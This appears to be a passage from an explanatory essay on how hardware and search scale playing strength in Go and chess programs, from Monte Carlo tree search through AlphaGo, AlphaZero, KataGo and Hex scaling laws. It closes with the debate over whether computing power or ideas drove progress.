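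These were matches between copies of one program. Members of a mailing list for Go programmers pooled their computers for a larger study on the 9×9 board, with thousands of games and a mixture of opponents, some of which did not use MCTS. They repeatedly doubled the playouts, up to 524,288 per move, and the ratings rose less with each doubling, so the slowdown also occurs outside self-play.

A rate of 100 points per doubling is a fair average for programs of about 2007 but a poor basis for extrapolation. In Bourki's figures for the full board, MoGo gained well over 100 points per doubling at 16,000 playouts per move and well under 100 at 256,000. Bourki and colleagues point out that published experiments usually use fewer playouts than real games, because long matches at full strength take too much computing, so the experiments tend to overstate how much a faster machine would help in a tournament.

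### Clusters and supercomputers

Playouts are independent of one another, so it's easy to run many at once. Searching the tree in parallel is harder, because each choice in the selection step depends on the results of earlier playouts. If 100 processors start together, they have the same statistics and would all follow the same path. One remedy, called virtual loss, is to count each running playout as a loss until it finishes, which steers the other processors towards different moves.

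On a cluster, the machines also have to exchange results over a network. In MoGo, each machine grew its own tree, and about three times a second the machines averaged their statistics for the most visited positions near the root. Bourki and colleagues compared this with a simpler scheme in which the machines combined their results only at the end of each move. With 40 machines and two seconds per move, the version that shared statistics during the search won 94% of its games on the 19×19 board and 64% on the 9×9 board.

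They also played 32 machines against smaller numbers:

| 32 machines against | 19×19 score | Gain | 9×9 score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.1% | 515 | 75.9% | 199 |
| 2 | 82.4% | 268 | 66.3% | 118 |
| 4 | 73.5% | 177 | 62.6% | 90 |
| 8 | 63.1% | 93 | 59.6% | 68 |
| 16 | 63.2% | 94 | 52.0% | 14 |

On the large board, 32 machines were 515 points stronger than one, a gain of 103 points per doubling. On the small board the gain was 40 points per doubling, and going from 16 machines to 32 added almost nothing. The large-board figures for 8 and 16 machines cannot both be exact, because the gap should be wider against 8 than against 16, but each has a margin of error of four to six percentage points.

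Schäfers (2014), in *Parallel Monte-Carlo Tree Search for HPC Systems*, spread the single search tree of his program Gomorra over all the machines and copied only the most visited positions to each of them. Six doublings of playouts on one machine gained more than 1,000 points in self-play, while six doublings of the number of machines gained about 700. The difference arises partly because playouts that run at the same time cannot use each other's results, and partly because the machines spent less of their time on playouts once there were more than 32 of them.

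Against a different program, Fuego, Gomorra gained only about 400 points from extra machines, and it became weaker with more than 32. Schäfers suggests that it gained more in self-play because both copies search much the same moves, so each can reuse more of its earlier work when the opponent replies.

Programs on such machines began to win handicap games against professionals. Couëtoux and colleagues list the important wins on the 19×19 board, including these:

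| Date | Program | Professional | Handicap |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2008 | MoGo | Kim Myungwan, 8 dan | 9 stones |
| December 2008 | Crazy Stone | Kaori Aoba, 4 dan | 7 stones |
| February 2009 | MoGo | Li-Chen Chien, 1 dan | 6 stones |
| November 2010 | Zen | Kaori Aoba, 4 dan | 5 stones |
| March 2012 | Zen | Masaki Takemiya, 9 dan | 4 stones |
| March 2013 | Crazy Stone | Yoshio Ishida, 9 dan | 4 stones |

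The list leaves out losses, so a program on it may have won only one game of three. In another of these games, a version of MoGo running on 800 processors of a Dutch supercomputer beat a 9-dan professional with a seven-stone handicap.

The handicap fell by five stones in three and a half years. Computers that double in speed every 18 months to two years would have doubled about twice in that time, which is worth less than two stones at the MoGo developer's rate. Larger machines may have added more, but better programs probably account for much of the rest. At the end of 2013 the best programs ranked as 6-dan amateurs, still about four stones behind the top professionals. On the 9×9 board the programs were roughly level with the professionals, although Zen had lost six games in a row to professionals in November 2012.

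### Positions that more playouts do not solve

Couëtoux and colleagues write that more playouts make MCTS programs stronger "with no apparent upper limit", but they also describe kinds of position in which extra playouts hardly help. Both can be true, because extra playouts improve most of a program's moves but don't fix certain mistakes, and strong opponents can steer the game towards positions where the program makes them.

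Capturing races, or semeai, are difficult for Monte Carlo tree search. In a capturing race, two neighbouring groups are trapped without two eyes, and each can survive only by capturing the other. The group that first runs out of liberties, the empty points next to it, is lost. A beginner can usually decide a simple race by counting. If each group has eight liberties of its own and Black moves first, Black wins by one move, in whatever order the two sides fill them. A program that searches every order has about 1.6 billion to examine. One that recognises repeated positions still has about 24,000 positions to examine, and must do so again whenever something changes elsewhere on the board. Beyond the tree, the playouts fill liberties more or less at random, so the wrong side often wins.

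Bourki and colleagues tested MoGo in two such positions. In one, Black had to play in the race at once. In the other, Black was two liberties ahead and had already won, so another move there was a waste. They also tried a separate solver that worked out each race exactly. One version gave extra weight to the solver's moves, another discarded every playout whose result contradicted the solver, and a third did both. The table shows how often each version chose a good move:

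| Version | Must play in the race, 1,000 playouts | Race already won, 1,000 playouts | Race already won, 30,000 playouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain MoGo | 32% | 100% | 58% |
| Extra weight for the solver's moves | 79% | 95% | 51% |
| Discarding wrong playouts | 24% | 93% | 0% |
| Both | 84% | 93% | 54% |

In the position where the race was already won, every version played worse with 30 times as many playouts. This was probably because Black still lost the race in some playouts, so an unnecessary extra move there raised Black's share of wins, and with more playouts the program chose that move more consistently. Discarding the playouts that Black lost didn't help, because the remaining ones could still include wasted moves. None of the versions with the solver beat plain MoGo in matches.

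RAVE also causes errors, as in a position that Martin Müller published. White has only one good move, and it loses in any playout where White plays it later instead of at once. The move therefore has a very poor RAVE average, and Müller's program Fuego did not find it. RAVE did not cause the errors in the two races, though, because Bourki and colleagues found that removing it did not solve them.

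In *Investigating the Limits of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods in Computer Go*, Huang and Müller tested ten leading programs of 2012 and 2013, most of them with between 1,000 and 128,000 playouts per move. They used 33 positions with a seki, a standoff in which neither side can capture the other without losing its own stones. A playout that does not recognise a seki will often move into it and lose the group. Fuego, whose playouts had no rule for seki, failed in about half the positions. Zen and Steenvreter, whose playouts contained much more Go knowledge, solved all 33 at their best. Only Aya gained much from extra playouts, rising from 27 solved positions at 1,000 to 32 at 128,000. GNU Go, which used hand-written rules, solved 29.

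A second set had 15 positions in which White was winning, but only if it defended two separate groups correctly. Suppose each group survives in 60% of the playouts. Both survive in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, so the program rates Black the favourite although White is winning. In a real game of this type, Fuego put its chances near 50% for thirty moves after its professional opponent regarded the game as over. Huang and Müller counted a position as solved if the program gave Black at most a 30% chance of winning. Fuego solved none of the 15, even with 128,000 playouts. When they made one of the two groups unconditionally safe, the search could often settle the other, since it had only one fight to read.

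Zen did by far the best on these positions. Its programmers describe its playouts as slow and full of Go knowledge, so it ran fewer playouts per second but got better results per playout.

### Gains against different opponents

Mistakes about races and sekis have little effect on results in self-play, because both copies make them, but a different type of program can exploit them. Bourki and colleagues report that Hideki Kato's MCTS program reached a plateau against GNU Go, beyond which more playouts did not raise its score. The MoGo developer's matches against GNU Go showed no such plateau, but they went no higher than eight million playouts per game, or roughly 64,000 per move.

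Coulom described the same effect in *Go questions*, a discussion among chess programmers. In his experience, an improvement against another Monte Carlo program was usually worth half as many points against GNU Go, and perhaps less against people. He had sometimes measured a gain of 100 points for Crazy Stone against other programs and then found almost none when it played people on KGS. These are one programmer's impressions, but Schäfers also found a larger gain in self-play (700 points) than against Fuego (400 points).

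At the time, professionals gave the best programs a handicap of about five stones, which Coulom equated with more than 1,000 points. He expected that making Crazy Stone a million times faster "would still not be enough to beat pros" and concluded that better algorithms were needed. A million is about 20 doublings, so he must have expected an average gain of no more than about 50 points per doubling against professionals.

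### Monte Carlo tree search on a 1995 computer

MCTS takes only a few lines to describe, and Brügmann had described playouts for Go in 1993. Nobody seems to have tested how strong an MCTS program would have been on the computers of that time, but published playout speeds allow a rough estimate for a 100 MHz Pentium, a home computer processor of 1995.

In 2003, Bouzy and Helmstetter's Oleg ran 10,000 playouts per second on the 9×9 board with a 2 GHz computer. The Pentium's clock is 20 times slower, which gives 500 per second. The older processor also does less work per cycle, and MoGo's playouts check rules and patterns. Guessing that each of these halves the speed gives about 125 playouts per second.

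At 125 playouts per second, 3,000 playouts take 24 seconds and 10,000 take 80. Each player makes about 30 moves in a 9×9 game, so the program would need 12 minutes per game with 3,000 playouts per move, which scored 69% against GNU Go, and 40 minutes with 10,000, which scored 82%. Even if the true speed were a quarter of this estimate, the weaker version would need only 48 minutes. GNU Go in 2007 was probably stronger than any program available in 1995, so a 1995 home computer could have run a better 9×9 program than any that existed then. The hardware overhang on the small board was therefore about ten years.

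A position in the tree needs about four numbers for each of up to 81 moves, or 1.3 kilobytes, so 10,000 positions would have taken 13 megabytes, more memory than many home computers had in 1995. The program could have saved most of that by adding a position to the tree only after visiting it several times.

The estimate is less favourable on the full board. Schäfers measured about 30,000 playouts per second for the program Pachi on 16 cores running at 2.6 GHz, or 1,900 per core. The Pentium's clock was 26 times slower and it did a quarter to half as much work per cycle, so it would have run 18 to 36 playouts per second, or 65,000 to 130,000 in a game with an hour of thinking time. MoGo needed a million to match GNU Go, which is three to four doublings more. At 100 points per doubling, MoGo on the Pentium would have been 300 to 400 points weaker than GNU Go, or three to four stones. The gap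 could be larger, because each doubling adds more strength when there are few playouts.

A group with 32 such computers on a fast network might have closed most of that gap. MoGo gained 515 points in self-play matches by using 32 machines, which corresponds to about 260 points against GNU Go by Coulom's rule.

Better software would have helped too. Participants in *Go questions* describe Crazy Stone as running on 24 cores. If the 6-dan programs of 2013 used that much hardware, they had 1,200 to 2,500 times the speed of the Pentium, or ten to eleven doublings. At a little less than one rank per doubling, the same software would have played at about 5 kyu on the 1995 machine. This was the best rank that programs without MCTS reached on KGS, and it would have been very good for 1995. No computer available then was fast enough for professional strength.

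Developing the program on the Pentium would have been harder than running it. Gelly and Silver played 2,300 games for each setting of k they tried. At 12 minutes per game, testing one setting would have taken 19 days.

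## Neural networks in Go and chess: computing for training and for search

Monte Carlo tree search depends on playouts, which often give the wrong winner of a capturing race no matter how many the program runs. In October 2015 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 on the full board without a handicap. Its main advance was using neural networks to judge positions and choose moves. A neural network is a formula with a very large number of weights, which a training program adjusts until the outputs match a set of examples.

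These programs therefore need computing power for both training and play. Training happens once, before any game, and takes many processors for days or weeks. During play, the program runs the trained network on the positions it examines at each move.

### How AlphaGo used its networks

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, trained two main networks. One of them, the policy network, gives each legal move a probability. It learned from 28 million positions in games between strong human players and predicted the human's move 57% of the time on positions it had not seen, compared with 44% for the best earlier result. A second version then played 1.28 million games against earlier copies, and training raised the probability of moves that had led to wins. Without looking ahead, this version won 85% of its games against Pachi,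 an MCTS program that ran 100,000 playouts per move.

The value network estimates which player will win. When first trained on human games, it memorised their results, and its error on new positions was twice its error on the training positions. The team therefore generated 30 million games of self-play and trained the network on only one position from each. One run of the network was then almost as accurate as averaging many games played out by the policy network, and took 15,000 times less computing.

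The search scores each move in the tree as

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where P is the policy network's probability for the move and the other letters mean the same as in UCT. If two moves have done equally well and have probabilities of 40% and 1%, the first gets about 39 visits before the second gets one. On a board with 250 legal moves, the program can ignore most of them. At each new position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one fast playout.

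Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo with parts of this design removed. Every version had five seconds per move on a machine with 48 ordinary processors (CPUs) and 8 graphics processors (GPUs), which run neural networks much faster:

| Policy network | Value network | Playouts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 2890 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 2416 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 2177 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 2077 |
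| No | Yes | No | 1655 |
| Yes, without search | No | No | 1517 |
| No | No | Yes | 1457 |

Crazy Stone, the best of the older programs, had a rating of 1929 in the same tournament. Adding the two networks to the version that used only playouts raised its rating by 1,433 points. The playout-only version did not use the GPUs, so the gain came from extra computing power as well as better judgement.

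### AlphaGo's rating by number of processors

A further test gave AlphaGo two seconds per move and varied the hardware and the number of search threads, the processes that extend the tree at the same time:

| Search threads | CPUs | GPUs | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 8 | 2203 |
| 4 | 48 | 8 | 2564 |
| 16 | 48 | 8 | 2778 |
| 40 | 48 | 1 | 2181 |
| 40 | 48 | 2 | 2738 |
| 40 | 48 | 4 | 2850 |
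| 40 | 48 | 8 | 2890 |
| 12 | 428 | 64 | 2937 |
| 24 | 764 | 112 | 3079 |
| 40 | 1,202 | 176 | 3140 |
| 64 | 1,920 | 280 | 3168 |

A second GPU added 557 points, probably because one GPU could not run both networks fast enough. Going from two to four added 112, and from four to eight only 40. Going from 8 to 280 GPUs (5.1 doublings) added 278 points, about 54 per doubling. Deep Blue's gain over Deep Blue Jr. was similar, at 43 to 75 points per doubling.

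Fan Hui was rated 2908. By the Elo formula, AlphaGo would have scored about 47% against him on one machine and about 79% with the 176 GPUs it used in the match. The extra hardware turned an even match into a likely win, but the networks had first closed a gap of about 1,000 points between the older programs and Fan Hui. The prediction is rough, since only ten games connect the programs' ratings to his, and he won two of the five informal games, which were played at a faster pace.

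### AlphaGo Zero with and without search

In 2017 DeepMind introduced a program that learned without human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe AlphaGo Zero, which has a single network for both moves and positions and runs no playouts. Each step down its search tree ends with one run of the network on a new position. Training repeats a cycle:

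1. The program plays against itself, examining 1,600 positions per move.
2. The training program adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the share of visits that each move received in the search, and its estimates come closer to the actual results.
3. The improved network guides the next games, so the search becomes stronger too.

The search usually finds better moves than the network alone, so the network can keep learning from it. Training in effect stores the results of billions of searches in the weights.

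Silver and colleagues rated the versions of AlphaGo with five seconds per move. TPUs are Google's own chips for neural networks:

| Version | Hardware during play | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, 2015 | 176 GPUs | 3144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3739 |
| AlphaGo Master, January 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 4 TPUs | 5185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | | 3055 |

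Search added 2,130 Elo points to AlphaGo Zero's rating. During training, the program examined 1,600 positions in about 0.4 seconds, so at the same speed it would examine 20,000 in five seconds. Going from one position to 20,000 takes 14.3 doublings, so the average gain was about 150 points per doubling.

Without any search, the network was only 89 points weaker than AlphaGo Fan, whose search used 176 GPUs. Computing done during training had replaced nearly all of that search. Design changes also helped. Among networks trained on the same set of games, a newer type of layer added over 600 points, and merging the two networks into one added about another 600.

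### AlphaZero and Stockfish

AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and shogi. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports a 100-game chess match against Stockfish at one minute per move. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, a score of 64%, which corresponds to a lead of 100 Elo points. Stockfish examined about a thousand times as many positions as AlphaZero.

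The paper also plots each program's rating, measured relative to Stockfish with 40 milliseconds per move, against its thinking time. AlphaZero gained more from extra time than Stockfish did. Its developers concluded that this cast doubt on the common belief that alpha-beta search is inherently better for chess. The plot does not compare the programs at equal computing power, because they ran on different kinds of chip and AlphaZero did far more arithmetic per position. Frequent draws may also explain part of Stockfish's smaller gain. Stockfish later combined alpha-beta search with a small neural network.

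Draws are much rarer in Go than in chess, and the gains from search stayed large. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *ELF OpenGo*, rebuilt AlphaZero at Facebook and published the program. They matched the final network against a copy that examined half as many positions, over a range from 800 to 25,600 positions per move. The copy with more positions won 80% to 90% of its games as White but only 55% to 75% as Black. White received 7.5 points for moving second, which seems to favour White at this level, so the average of the two colours is a fairer measure. That average is roughly 75%, or about 190 Elo points per doubling, close to the 200 that Tian and colleagues give. The win rate as Black fell towards 50% as the search grew, so the gain per doubling was probably falling.

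A smaller test on consumer hardware gave similar numbers. In *The scaling of Deep Learning MCTS Go engines*, Laskos played a commercial version of Crazy Stone with neural networks against itself, giving one side ten seconds per move and the other five. Doubling the time added 168 points on a phone and 147 on a personal computer about ten times as fast. Each match had only 80 games, so the 21-point difference could easily be due to chance.

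### What training cost

DeepMind did not publish the total computing power used to train AlphaGo Zero. The first training run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. Tian and colleagues give the speed of one of its self-play machines as 2.5 moves per second, and a game lasts perhaps 200 moves. At that speed, playing all the games in three days would have taken about 1,500 machines running nonstop. A later run produced the version rated 5185 and played 29 million games over 40 days.

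The published figures for other programs allow a rough comparison:

| Program | Processors | Time | Processor-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, 2015 | 50 GPUs | 29 days | 1,450 |
| AlphaZero in Go, to match AlphaGo Zero's three-day run | 5,000 TPUs for self-play | 8 hours | 1,670 |
| ELF OpenGo | 2,000 GPUs for self-play | 16 days | 32,000 |
| KataGo, 2019 | Fewer than 30 GPUs | 19 days | Under 570 |

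Only the last two rows are closely comparable, because the chips differ in speed and the AlphaGo figure covers only the time for training its three main networks. David Wu, who wrote KataGo, reported in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) that KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo's final network with about a fiftieth of the computation. The table gives a factor of 56. Either saving is equivalent to more than five doublings of computation, and it came from changes to the method.

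Two of Wu's changes show how this was possible. AlphaZero searches every move of a training game equally deeply, although each game gives the network only one result to learn from. KataGo does a quick search for most moves and a full search for only some, so it finishes more games in the same time. It also learns to predict who will own each point at the end, which gives the network up to 361 more facts to learn from in each game. Part of the saving came from human knowledge of Go, because this second change and some of the facts about the position that Wu supplied to the network are specific to the game.

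### Training against search in Hex

Large Go programs cost too much to train hundreds of times, so experiments on how training computation affects playing strength use smaller games. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) uses Hex, in which two players place stones on a diamond-shaped board and each tries to connect two opposite sides. The rules are the same on any size of board, there are no draws, and a program called MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9.

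Jones trained about 200 networks with the AlphaZero method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, using about 500 hours on a single type of consumer GPU. He varied network size and training length, and saved 2,800 copies of the networks during training. Each copy played 1,024 games against every other copy for the same board size. He set perfect play at a rating of zero and recorded the best rating that any network reached for each amount of training computation.

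On every board the curve had three parts. With too little training the program played at random, then its rating rose in a straight line against the logarithm of the computation, and finally it levelled off at perfect play. Jones fitted the same formula to all the boards, and for the rising part it is

rating = 510 × log10(C) − 430 × s − 4400

where C is the number of arithmetic operations in training and s is the length of the board's side. The table applies the formula to four of the boards:

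| Board | Operations needed for perfect play | Rating of random play |
|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 1.4 × 10^11 | −240 |
| 5×5 | 7 × 10^12 | −780 |
| 7×7 | 3.4 × 10^14 | −1320 |
| 9×9 | 1.6 × 10^16 | −1860 |

Adding a row and a column to the board multiplies the computation needed for perfect play by seven, so the largest board takes over 100,000 times as much as the smallest. Formulas fitted only to the small boards predicted the results on larger ones well. Jones writes that the gap between random and perfect play grows by 500 points with each increase in board size, but his fitted values give 270. The smaller figure agrees with the gap of about 2,000 points he reports for the 9×9 board.

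A gain of 510 points for ten times the computation is 154 per doubling. The gain depends somewhat on the opponents. When Jones rated every network by games against one top program, the gain for ten times the computation rose to 600 points, or 181 per doubling.

He also varied the number of positions that the trained programs examined per move on the 9×9 board. With ten times as much training, a program could reach the same rating with about one-fifteenth as much search, for example by examining about four positions per move instead of 64. This trade-off held until the search was down to a single position. If it also holds along the rising part of the curve, doubling the search adds about 131 rating points, slightly less than doubling the training.

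Whether more training or more search takes less computing overall depends on how often the program plays. A network that could play perfect 9×9 Hex needed about 500,000 operations per position, so cutting the search from 64 positions to four saves 30 million operations per move. Raising the training from 10^15 operations to 10^16 adds nine million billion operations, and the smaller search makes up for this only after about 300 million moves. Jones was at first surprised that training and search could replace each other so easily. He explained that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

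### Power laws in other board games

Jones summarised his slope as a rule that a program with twice its opponent's computation wins about two thirds of the games. He compared this to a lottery in which each player draws random numbers in proportion to its computing power and the highest number wins. A player with two numbers against one wins with a probability of exactly 2/3, which the Elo formula converts to 120 points per doubling or 400 per tenfold increase. Jones noted that he had no evidence that Hex works this way. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses the lottery's 400 points as a reference line for AI systems working on open-ended tasks. A steeper curve means a system uses extra computing power better than it would by making independent attempts and keeping the best.

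Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, put such results in a common form. They define a player's strength γ so that its expected score against an opponent is its own γ divided by the sum of the two. A rating is then 400 × log10(γ). If the rating rises in a straight line against the logarithm of the computation C, strength follows a power law,

γ ∝ C^α

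where α is the gain in rating for a tenfold increase, divided by 400. The lottery has α = 1 and Jones's Hex results about 1.3.

Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero programs of many sizes on Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players try to line up five pieces and rotate a quarter of the board after each move. In both games α was 0.55, or 66 points per doubling, less than half of Jones's figure. They could not explain the difference, but suggested that it might come from the games themselves or from Jones making his networks deeper as well as wider. Doubling the training computation therefore does not add a fixed amount of playing strength, even for one method on small boards.

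In the second law, strength grew with the number of weights to the power of 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago, when training was long enough not to be the limit. Dividing the exponent for training computation, 0.55, by 0.88 gives 0.625, the power at which the best network size grows with computation. With ten times the training computation, the best network is about four times as large. By this rule, the networks of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were far too small for the computation DeepMind used to train them. That is a long extrapolation from simple networks on small boards, and Go may follow a different rule.

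Larger networks do not always play better. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024), the same researchers found that the ratings of programs for checkers and Oware, an African game of counting and capturing seeds, rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Oware programs with other training settings reached higher ratings, so perfect play did not cause the decline. In both games, many different sequences of moves lead to the same few endings, so late positions are unusually common in the training games. The larger networks judged these endings more accurately but the more important early positions less accurately.

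*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that in Craftax, a single-player survival video game, the best network size also follows a power law in training computation. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that a power law can make progress look endless in a game with no known perfect strategy. Chess programs may keep getting stronger with exponentially more computing, although they have long been able to beat any human.

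### Testing KataGo with a hostile opponent

Nearly all these ratings come from matches between closely related programs. Tian and colleagues call self-play ratings "inflated" because a network's rating rises whenever it beats the version just before it, even if it has become worse against older ones. A rating method that compared all versions with each other showed ELF OpenGo getting weaker between 300,000 and 400,000 training steps, but its self-play rating did not show this decline.

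At the end of training, the network still made mistakes in some of the 100 test positions with ladders, which are long chains of forced moves across the board that beginners learn to read early. Examining 6,400 positions per move instead of 1,600 reduced the mistakes but did not eliminate them. Despite this weakness, an early version beat four leading professionals 20–0. Its estimated chance of winning fell suddenly in several of those games, but the professionals could not keep their advantage.

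In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues deliberately searched for such weaknesses. They trained a program only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker lets KataGo surround a small group with a ring of connected stones and then surrounds the ring. KataGo evaluates the ring as safe until it is too late. The attacker won more than 97% of its games when KataGo searched about 4,000 positions per move, a level that the researchers considered superhuman, yet it lost to human amateurs.

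More search weakened the attack but did not defeat it. KataGo scored 3% when it examined 4,000 positions per move, which puts it about 600 Elo points behind the attacker, and it still lost most games at ten million positions per move. That increase is about 11 doublings, so KataGo gained at most about 54 points per doubling against this opponent. ELF OpenGo gained nearly 200 per doubling against copies of itself, though with smaller searches. Extra search mostly corrects errors that it can reach within the tree, but the network made the same mistake about the ring in position after position.

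The ratings still have some use, because a player who does not know the trick will lose to KataGo. But the attacker beat KataGo and lost to amateurs whom KataGo would beat easily, and a single rating per player cannot represent all three results.

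## Was computing power the limit, in games and beyond them?

In nearly every experiment, a faster computer or a longer search made a program stronger, but that alone does not show that slow computers held the field back. People who have looked at the whole history of computer chess and Go disagree about whether the limit was speed or ideas.

### Champions that searched faster

Until 1997 the strongest chess machine was usually the one that searched fastest. Belle in 1978 and ChipTest in 1987 both searched faster than the main rivals they beat. Search speed doubled about every 16 months in the 19 years between Belle's first championship and Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov.

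Slower programs sometimes did better than faster ones. Hitech examined fewer positions per second than Belle but had a higher rating by 1990, and in 1995 Fritz, a program for personal computers, beat the prototype of Deep Blue.

After 1997 the pattern ended. The method Regan used to rate Deep Blue at 2850 gives 2905 ± 165 for Pocket Fritz, a chess program on a phone, at a 2009 tournament where it scored 9.5 out of 10. This was partly because programmers learned to use ordinary processors better. Once processors handled 64 bits at a time, a program could store the squares of each piece as a single number, with one bit per square, and update a rook's possible moves in two machine cycles. Belle had needed special circuits for such work.

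Moravec's 1998 chart of chess ratings presented successive champions as a trend. Regan writes that the straight line up to Deep Thought 2 "seems to justify" the forecast of a 3400 rating, which Deep Blue then failed to reach. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) reprints a graph of historical chess ratings. Ten of them come from Moravec and belong to programs by five groups, from MacHack to Deep Blue. Each newer machine also ran a newer program, so Moravec's chart cannot separate the effect of speed from that of programming.

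### Sutton's essay and Brooks's reply

The best-known general argument for computing power comes from Rich Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from the results of their own actions. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, described a pattern that he saw in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision:

1. Researchers build their own knowledge of the subject into their programs.
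2. This helps in the short term.
3. Later the gains stop, and the built-in knowledge even gets in the way.
4. A breakthrough comes from general methods, search and learning, that can use far more computing power.

He thinks this happens because computing becomes exponentially cheaper while researchers plan as if the amount available to them were fixed. A project of a few years ends too soon for them to see the benefit of waiting for faster machines. He wrote that "the only thing that matters in the long run is the leveraging of computation".

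Go fits this pattern well. Programmers spent thirty years writing patterns and rules, and programs using Monte Carlo tree search overtook the resulting programs within a few years. Chess fits less neatly. Sutton credits the 1997 victory to "massive, deep search" rather than human knowledge, but Deep Blue's chips recognised about 8,000 patterns, and its team spent most of the time between the two matches on the evaluation function. The scientist Michael Nielsen therefore calls Deep Blue a hybrid of search and expert knowledge, though he accepts that AlphaZero supports Sutton. Chess gave Sutton's view its strongest support in 2023, when Stockfish replaced its hand-written evaluation function with a learned one, but hand-written functions had by then helped chess programs for decades.

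The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton a week later in *A Better Lesson*, granting that Sutton had many good examples but objecting to his conclusion. *The Wrong Classroom* (2019), another reply to Sutton, summarises Brooks's objection that people had to use their ingenuity to make search and learning work at all, so the successes were never pure search or pure learning. *Rodney Brooks* (2019), a comment on Brooks's post, quotes his view that for most learning problems "a human is needed to design a specific network architecture".

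AlphaGo Zero supports this, because two changes to its network design each added about 600 rating points. Sutton could reply that neither change contains any knowledge of Go. Both are general ideas that help a program use its computing power, which is the kind of work he recommends.

The two men therefore disagree less about the facts than about which human contributions to count. Sutton's essay argues that general methods beat knowledge of a particular subject as computers get faster. That can be true even while a field still lacks the right general method, as computer Go probably did for about ten years on the small board.

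### Ratings regressed on computing power

The argument from champions rests only on winners, but *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, by Neil Thompson, Shuning Ge and Gabriel Manso, covers many more programs. For chess, they collected programs from 1957 to 2019 and rated them by their games against people until 2006 and against other programs afterwards. For Go, they used programs since 1990 and calculated ratings from the opponent's rank and the number of handicap stones. They then fitted a straight line to the ratings against the logarithm of computing power.

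Two rising trends can correlate without one causing the other, so they also ran a stricter test on first differences. They checked whether larger increases in computing power from one data point to the next went with larger increases in rating.

| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Programs in the main regression | 31 | 104 |
| Measure of computing power | Positions per second | Arithmetic operations per second |
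| Gain for ten times the computing power | 242 points | 246 points |
| Gain per doubling | 73 points | 74 points |
| Variation in ratings that the line accounts for | 88% | 49% |
| Gain per doubling, first differences | 28 points | 63 points |
| Variation that first differences account for | 3% | 24% |

Neil Thompson and colleagues conclude that computing power explains 88% of the variation in chess performance and leaves 12% for everything else, including better algorithms. That split does not follow if hardware and software improved together. If computers double in speed every two years, each doubling by itself adds 50 points, and better programming adds 25 points a year, then after 20 years speed and programming have each added 500 points. A regression on speed alone would give 100 points per doubling and account for 100% of the variation, although half the gain came from programming.

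Their chess data look much like this example. Ratings rose by 37.6 points a year, and the logarithm of speed rose by 0.14 a year. Dividing the first by the second gives 269 points for a tenfold increase in speed, close to the regression's 242. The regression therefore adds little to the fact that both quantities rose steadily for sixty years.

Positions per second is also a poor measure of hardware, because it depends on the program. Ken Thompson made Belle 1.5 times as fast by changing its search method, and AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining about a thousandth as many positions.

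Taking first differences should remove the trend that computing power and playing strength share, and it cuts the gain for chess from 73 rating points per doubling of computing power to 28. The lower figure is unreliable, however, because the table for this test lists 82 observations although the main regression has only 31 programs, and the typical error is 1,767 points, half the rating of the strongest program in the data. Neil Thompson and colleagues also point out that the test is strict, since programmers may need time to make use of a faster machine. The result for Go is more reliable, and most of the gain remains.

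They base their claim that computing power causes the improvement less on these statistics than on experiments in each field and on spending. They argue that people who pay hundreds of millions of dollars for computers must have good reason to think the computers help. The experiments show that speed helps, but not that it accounts for 88% of the progress. Spending in chess after 1997 is also evidence against the claim, because the cost of the machines peaked with Deep Blue and then fell while ratings kept rising.

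Protein folding, another field they studied, shows how much a regression across programs can overstate the effect of computing power. Researchers score a predicted protein structure from 0 to 100 by how closely it matches the real one. Across five programs, including DeepMind's AlphaFold and AlphaFold 2, ten times the computing power was associated with 6.7 more points. The group behind Rosetta@home, a volunteer computing project, ran a single method with increasing computing power. For the hardest proteins, a tenfold increase added at most 3 points according to the study's text, but only 0.3 according to its table.

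Chess allows the same check, because self-play matches measure the gain from speed within one program. At 70 points per doubling, the usual figure among programmers, the yearly growth in speed would account for about 33 points of the yearly 37.6-point rise in ratings. But self-play probably exaggerates the gain. If it does so by the same ratio as it did for Stockfish 3 and 13, a doubling is worth about 42 points, and speed accounts for about 20 of the 37.6. By this rough method, speed produced between half and nine tenths of the rise in chess ratings.

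### McCarthy's complaint

John McCarthy (1989), who gave artificial intelligence its name, argued in *Making Computer Chess More Scientific* that computer chess had pursued speed at the expense of science. He recalled that the Soviet researcher Alexander Kronrod had called chess the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence, after the fruit fly that geneticists use in experiments, but wrote that chess had fulfilled that promise only to a small extent. He wrote that tournaments made programmers look one to three years ahead, and that the market for chess computers encouraged them to keep improvements secret. He attributed the best results since the 1960s to more powerful hardware and attention to detail rather than new ideas.

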